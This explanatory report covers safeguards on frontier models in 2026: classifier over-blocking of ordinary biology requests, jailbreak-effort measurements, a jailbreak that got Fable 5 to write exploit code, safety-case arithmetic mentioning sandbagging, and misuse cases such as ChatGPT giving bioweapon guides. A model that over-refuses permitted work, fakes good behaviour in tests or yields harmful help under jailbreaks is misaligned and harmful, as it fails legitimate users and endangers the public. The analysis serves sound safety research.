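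Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research, and its new models had become better at real laboratory science. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy better than specialized protein models did, without any training for the task. The company therefore chose to block most biology and chemistry requests at first and refine the classifiers later. It said waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

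Fable 5's safeguards held up well in early tests. An outside bounty program produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. One partner sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a short testing period. Anthropic concedes that preventing every such jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

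The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the rate was near 5%, about 50,000 of every million sessions would fall back to the weaker model. Even if as many as one session in 1,000 was malicious and the classifiers caught them all, 98% of those 50,000 would be harmless.

Those false alarms mostly affected people who work with biology. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test apparently run soon after the launch, put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 answered every question, but Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43: all 15 on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, nine of 15 on college chemistry and eight of 15 on college medicine. They blocked none on computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

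High-school biology fared worse than virology, a result the test's write-up emphasizes, but the gap could easily be due to chance because each subject had only 15 questions. Still, the result leaves little doubt that the classifiers at that time reacted to biology in general and barely distinguished dangerous questions from elementary ones. Computer security questions were not blocked, which fits Anthropic's description of the cybersecurity classifiers as looking more for attempts to carry out attacks than for textbook knowledge.

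Users reported the same thing. In *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist at Understanding AI asked what protein is and was downgraded to Opus 4.8, although the same question worked soon afterward. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help translate salmon, a program he maintains that measures gene activity from sequencing data, into another programming language. The task was pure software engineering, and earlier Claude models had handled similar ones without trouble, but Fable 5 flagged the request immediately. This looks like another case of filters reacting to vocabulary, as Wintermute and colleagues found.

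Vocabulary can't explain every case. Mike Famulare, who models the spread of disease at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that nearly every session on his account fell back to Opus 4.8 on the first message. In one session, he had typed only "hello!". *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, a news report from the week of the launch, includes his complaint and mentions many similar bug reports, but it does not establish what set off the classifier.

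A fallback can also be more disruptive than Anthropic describes. In the MMLU test, which used Anthropic's coding tool, blocked questions produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus 4.8. When one agent delegates work to others, such an error can halt the whole job.

Over-blocking also makes it harder to measure how good the model is. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects. It ranked at or near the top of independent tests when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but much lower on some when testers counted refusals as failures.

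Routing also has a security weakness. The attacker still gets an answer, so safety depends on the weaker model's capabilities and safeguards. The weaker model also keeps improving, and by August, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A fallback that gave an attacker little help in June may give more a year later, unless Anthropic strengthens the safeguards on its Opus models at the same rate.

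When users are told about the switch, attackers also learn which wordings fail. Anthropic initially planned to hide one of its safeguards, which would have given worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival AI models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust any answer, and the company reversed the plan within days. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction. On hazardous topics, a hidden downgrade would deny attackers useful feedback, but a doctor or vaccine researcher could not tell that an answer was deliberately poor.

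### The August revision

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. It had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. It had then used the revised rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier.

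The new classifier lets through most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and doctors can get more help with clinical work. It still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic considers dual-use. The company says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Anthropic describes the original classifier as having a wide safety margin, meaning that it blocked, as a precaution, requests that were almost certainly harmless. The revision narrowed this margin. A developer can do that by raising the threshold for blocking, which lets more harmful requests through, or by improving the classifier so that it separates harmful from harmless requests more accurately. The rewritten rules and new training data suggest that Anthropic mainly improved the classifier.

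The published evidence isn't enough to confirm this. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no detection rate from before or after the change. Blocks could have fallen by 85% with no loss of protection or with a considerable one. Comparing the share of the same set of jailbreaks that each version catches would settle the question.

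It is also unclear what fell by 85%. The August announcement applies the figure to biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the second description is right, the reduction for all biology requests could be smaller, because most professional questions still trigger the classifier.

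Complaints continued. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one observer who joked that the model still wouldn't explain how babies are made.

In September, Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity safeguards in a similar way for Fable 5.1. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write programs that exploit them. Requests for penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, still go to an Opus model. By then, the over-blocking had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and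 safeguards*, 2026).

### Vetted access

Vetting users helps when a developer can't tell from a request alone whether it came from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. Anthropic runs two programs, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, which give approved professionals a version of the model with looser safeguards in their field. The other safeguards stay in place, so a biologist in the life sciences program gets no extra help with hacking.

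The main drawback is that legitimate researchers have to wait for access or do without it. In August, Anthropic launched a subscription plan for scientists, but those in biology and chemistry could use it only with Opus-class models. In September, Mythos 5.1 came out, but only to a set of US organizations. Anthropic had expanded both programs by November, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Even so, an application process will tend to favor established institutions over students, independent researchers and people in countries that the programs don't yet cover.

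Vetting also concentrates the risk in approved accounts. An approved user might turn malicious or lose control of their account, and whoever holds it then faces weaker safeguards without needing a jailbreak. But there are few approved accounts, so they are easier to monitor.

### Monitoring accounts

Classifiers judge one conversation at a time, so they can miss an attacker who spreads a project over many harmless-looking requests. They also can't do much about an attacker who keeps repeating a tactic that rarely works. A developer that reviews an account's whole history can notice the failed attempts and ban the user before one succeeds.

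Testers in a bounty program found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's final system, but they could keep trying however often the classifier stopped them. An ordinary user who triggered it hundreds of times could lose their account. The time and number of attempts needed to find a jailbreak therefore matter almost as much as whether one exists. But once someone has found a working jailbreak, another person may be able to use it on the first try and leave little trace of preparation.

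Attackers can also divide their attempts among accounts. Anthropic reports that companies trying to copy its models have used thousands of fake accounts. And developers can't monitor open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

Safeguards that rely on stored conversations reduce customers' privacy. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. It said it would use the data only for safety purposes, such as detecting new jailbreaks and attacks that span many requests, and for reducing false alarms. Customers objected, and with Fable 5.1 the company announced a system in which businesses store the data on cloud servers they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, so Anthropic can't search their old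 conversations for slow or scattered attacks.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the model

The safeguards described so far limit what a capable model will give a particular user. A developer could instead leave hazardous material out of the training data, or use unlearning to remove the knowledge afterward. If this worked, a jailbreak could get past the model's refusal, but the answer would contain no useful hazardous information. This is also one of the few safeguards that could protect an open-weight model, because the model would still lack the knowledge after a user switched off its refusals.

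Li and colleagues' results with unlearning are encouraging, but Sharma and colleagues cite studies in which it failed to erase the knowledge completely. They also consider filtering the training data too inflexible. A developer that filtered out too much or too little would have to repeat much of the original training, whereas Anthropic rewrote its biology rules and retrained a classifier within several weeks.

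Removing hazardous knowledge from a model also withholds it from every user, including those with a legitimate need. Anthropic can offer Mythos's biology abilities to vetted scientists only because the underlying model still has them. Withholding the knowledge from everyone is a serious drawback because ordinary and hazardous virology overlap. A developer could train two models, one with the knowledge and one without, but would have to pay for both.

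A model that lacks hazardous knowledge might still work out part of an answer by reasoning, or find it through a search tool. Removing such knowledge probably works best for specialized details that are hard to find or deduce, and that few legitimate users need.

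## When a safeguard counts as good enough

Developers can't promise that nobody will ever get a dangerous answer out of their models, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They can do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case against misuse. The simpler one is that the model can't give serious help with a weapon, so it matters little whether it refuses. If the model can give such help, the safety case has to be based on its safeguards.

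Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology research. The company can't give the same assurance about its current models.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a full safeguards-based case for a hypothetical developer. Its central claim is that the model does not raise the expected amount of large-scale harm above a threshold, *T*. Without the detail, a case like this needs four premises:

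| Premise | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows what the model can do | Tests of a helpful-only version; studies with human participants | Sandbagging; better elicitation after release; a route to harm that nobody tested |
| Getting past the safeguards takes a lot of effort | Timed attacks by skilled, well-paid testers | A universal jailbreak that spreads; a cheap automated attack |
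| The answers add little to what an attacker could do anyway | Comparisons with weaker models and other tools; human studies | A jailbreak that keeps the model's full ability, if no other tool is as good |
| The developer notices misuse and stops it in time | Records of detection, bans and repairs | Harm that takes only a few requests; hidden traffic; a filter that isn't running |

A strong premise can partly make up for a weak one. If a model's answers add almost nothing to what a search engine provides, an easy jailbreak does little damage.

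Tests show what a model can do only if it behaves the same way in tests as in use. In their example, Clymer and colleagues set aside the risk that it doesn't, partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety testing. A developer making the same case today would need newer evidence.

### From effort to risk

To decide how much effort is enough, Clymer and colleagues use a simple model of attackers. They consider novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend at least two weeks on an attempt. The yearly risk is

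risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The uplift from a model is the risk with the safeguarded model available minus the risk with no model.

In this calculation, safeguards delay the attacker. Without safeguards, an attacker who makes *Q* requests a day reaches request *r* after *r*/*Q* days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes *E*(*r*) days in total, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days.

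Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers, can use two a day, and has a 10% chance of success after using them all. Without safeguards, this takes 50 days. If jailbreaking adds a day per answer, it takes 150 days. If half of attackers would persist for 50 days but only a tenth for 150, the safeguards cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 5% to 1%.

A universal jailbreak shortens the delay a safeguard causes because the attacker has to find it only once. If finding it takes a week and it then works on every question, the attacker finishes in 57 days instead of 150, and the chance of success returns to nearly 5%. If the attacker can copy it from a website, the delay almost disappears.

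The measurement of *E*(*r*) has to be conservative. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are more skilled than a typical novice, earn large sums for succeeding, and can look for jailbreaks on social media and black markets as an attacker would. The developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts, since actual bans would interrupt the test, and adds the time a second team needed to get around a ban.

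The researchers call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It is more useful for showing which measurements matter than for producing a reliable estimate.

### Expert time as a measure

The best published figures on the effort needed to jailbreak a model come from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. In one comparison on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one for a leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

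Experts broke both systems, so a pass-or-fail test would not distinguish them. An attack success rate would not distinguish them well either, because it measures how often a finished jailbreak works and leaves out the effort of finding it. A tactic that works on 90% of questions gets the same score whether it took a minute or a month to develop. The time needed to find a jailbreak reflects that effort, and it can be compared directly with how long an attacker will persist and how long a developer needs to respond.

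The fortyfold increase comes from comparing only two systems. Part of the increase is because the expert broke the first with a publicly known weakness but had to invent a new attack for the second.

The gain was also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies reports that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. GPQA scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and AISI thinks how much effort a developer puts into defenses matters most.

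Later figures don't continue the upward trend. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. AISI also broke Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours and extended the attack to longer agent tasks within days. CNAS does not describe the Fable 5 attack as universal.

Better attack tools can shorten these times even if a safeguard hasn't changed, and AISI had developed a powerful automated attack in February. The times therefore don't show that safeguards stopped improving. Because expert time depends on the particular attackers as well as the particular defenders, a developer has to keep measuring it after release.

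Seven hours is also less than one working day, so it supports a safety case only if most attackers are much slower than AISI's experts and can't get a jailbreak from someone faster. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, which addresses the first condition but not the second.

### What the answers are worth

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume in a safety case that a successful jailbreak will make a model's answers less accurate, since the strongest Claude model they tested lost little accuracy under most of their jailbreaks. AISI likewise says its universal jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

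A developer should assume that a jailbroken model is as helpful as the helpful-only version unless it has evidence to the contrary. Clymer and colleagues allow for such evidence by scoring each jailbroken answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model). But a low score applies only to the jailbreaks tested, and a different jailbreak may produce more helpful answers.

The same caution applies to the 40% average loss in Zhu and colleagues' small agent test. An attacker who could choose would use whichever jailbreak got past the classifiers with the smallest loss, so the average is the wrong figure to put in a safety case.

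The premise of limited uplift therefore holds only if the unguarded model helps an attacker little more than everything else they could use. The evidence for this is getting weaker. The large laboratory trial described earlier found no clear benefit from models, but it tested models from mid-2025. In AISI's own research, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet.

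### Time to notice and respond

Because a safeguard can fail after release, the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case keeps paying testers to attack it. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguard or restrict access.

To check whether a month is soon enough, the researchers simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that nobody could block. Risk rose quickly but still took three months to cross the threshold. The inputs were illustrative, so a real developer would have to estimate its own margin.

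This reasoning fails for harms that take only a few days or a few requests. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. Some cyberattacks may be among these, since a single working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) can break into many systems.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, but only Fable was open to the public. Anthropic says the model underlying both is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled people.

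On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the ban the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read the report at Anthropic's request, without payment. She told The Atlantic, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that Fable had refused one wording of a request about deliberately flawed code and accepted another. She called this "the model working as intended" for defense.

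The government has explained its actions in much less detail. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, cites reports that officials saw a threat to national security and worried about China's access to the model. CNAS adds that officials attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", and that they acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable the model.

Three days after launch, outsiders had got past safeguards on a model with exceptional hacking ability. The best argument for the order is that officials couldn't yet know whether the technique worked only on minor flaws or would also expose serious ones that no other model could find. They could reverse a suspension, and did, but they couldn't take back unknown vulnerabilities from a foreign intelligence service. It also isn't obvious that they should have waited for a judgment from Anthropic, which stood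 to lose money from a withdrawal.

Anthropic's best argument is that the order set a standard no model could meet. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It argues that if one such jailbreak justified a recall, that standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. AISI's results support this, since it had found universal jailbreaks, which are much more serious, in every system it had tested.

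Anthropic also questioned whether the order helped. It found that weaker models, such as GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, also spotted these flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Those models stayed available, so people still had access to the demonstrated abilities after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

This evidence shows that Amazon's examples were easy, but not that the technique would have failed on harder ones. Anthropic's most important claim is that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the list of models that could repeat the examples doesn't establish that.

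Anthropic's description of the incident also changed. On June 12 it mentioned only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and on June 30 it added the exploit code. It called all of this routine defensive work. But when Anthropic later published its classifiers' categories, it listed exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block.

The claim about halting all new models defeats a rule that any jailbreak is disqualifying, but not a rule based on severity. Both sides needed a severity rule, and neither had one. They also lacked a shared definition of a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic had just disputed another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, saying it wasn't a real one.

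### Grading a jailbreak's severity

CNAS and Anthropic have each proposed grading jailbreaks by how dangerous the unlocked abilities are, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, and how easily others could obtain it. CNAS also considers whether the jailbreak works in long agent tasks as well as single exchanges. In Anthropic's draft, which covers cybersecurity, the grade also depends on how much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack. The sum of the four scores determines a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

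Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021 would have been serious, but one that revealed it today would get level 0 because every security scanner now detects it. Amazon's technique would probably also get level 0 if Anthropic's account of it is right.

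This is sensible for one software flaw, but less so for dangerous abilities in general. If several developers release models that can help with the same attack, each can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its model adds little. The total risk could grow even as every individual score fell. A safety case therefore needs to address both the total risk and the developer's own contribution. Anthropic's August risk report does so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the commentator Zvi.

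### What a fix for one technique shows

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining cases might reveal some information but not enough to help an attacker. The company admits that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, which Poireault (2026) also notes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

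The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem. Anthropic trained the classifier specifically to block this technique, so the figure provides very little evidence about how well it would block others. Attackers who know that a technique has stopped working will try a different one.

Even for this technique, the figure covers only one attempt. Repeated attempts would raise an attacker's chance of success, unless the same few requests always get through or Anthropic bans the account first.

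Testing the classifier on variants that Anthropic had left out of its training would give better evidence about other techniques, as would timing how long new experts take to get past the old and new safeguards. Anthropic published neither result, and did not say how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks. It reports that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the same Commerce Department that issued the order, tested both versions and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the new classifier can't be what made the system good enough.

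The fix seemed even less important after September, when Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. Most of what the jailbreak had obtained in June was then no longer forbidden.

### Misuse in real use

Tests before release can't show whether a safeguard keeps running afterward. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had not covered its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's headline gives the number of conversations: *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

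Contractors are easier to identify than members of the public, and the gap doesn't show that any of them misused the model. But a safety case assumes that its safeguards stay in place, and here the developer didn't notice for eleven months that one was missing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's commentary, reports that Anthropic raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". No jailbreak test would have found this problem, because testers attack a system with its classifiers switched on.

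Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biology research that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a mosquito-borne virus more harmful. The block led Anthropic to investigate and discover a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May. The operator returned within days and changed the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to a more permissive competitor.

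In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. Classifiers on the stronger models would have blocked the work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models Anthropic offered. Anthropic estimates that these models mostly provided clerical help.

Classifiers did not stop the other three projects. Because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, Opus 5 drafted a full grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead with little interference. Anthropic had designed its classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, not to judge experts' work on new molecules that might become medicines.

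These cases partly support the premise about detection. A block can expose a much larger operation, and strong classifiers did push people toward weaker models. But the cases also show that a ban may last only days, and that an attacker who finds one model hard to jailbreak can switch to another. If the attacker switches, the time needed to jailbreak Claude is no longer a good measure of how long the attacker is delayed.

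They also fall outside a safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues describe, which covers novices. The users were trained scientists, some with state support and their own laboratories. A developer could show that novices pose little risk and still know almost nothing about the risk from experts. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology abilities only to users it has vetted.

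Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because Anthropic chose notable ones and can only report misuse it detected. A search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

In July, a Wall Street Journal investigation reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI had internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk that summer but lowered the rating in the fall, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

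The number of requests is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether the answers made users more able to cause harm. A guide can be easy to follow and still not work, or contain nothing that a library doesn't. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) calls the answers workable, but people disagree about how much risk they added. The investigation is stronger evidence against the assumption that developers stop misuse in time. OpenAI suspended the accounts after some users already had the instructions, and it did not report the users to the authorities.

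### Who sets the threshold, and for how long

Clymer and colleagues let the developer choose the value of *T*, and there is no agreed figure. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objects to companies making such judgments for the whole of society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight" (Associated Press, carried by ABC7 Chicago as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026). Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). The Fable 5 order was a government review of a sort, but Anthropic didn't learn what the standard was until after it had failed to meet it.

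A threshold also needs a time limit. AISI points out that the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so a dangerous ability will eventually appear in models with weak safeguards or none. Strong safeguards on the leading models create a delay, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", that gives others time to prepare, for example by repairing vulnerable software. By this standard, a safeguard that experts will eventually break can still be good enough if it holds until those preparations are finished.
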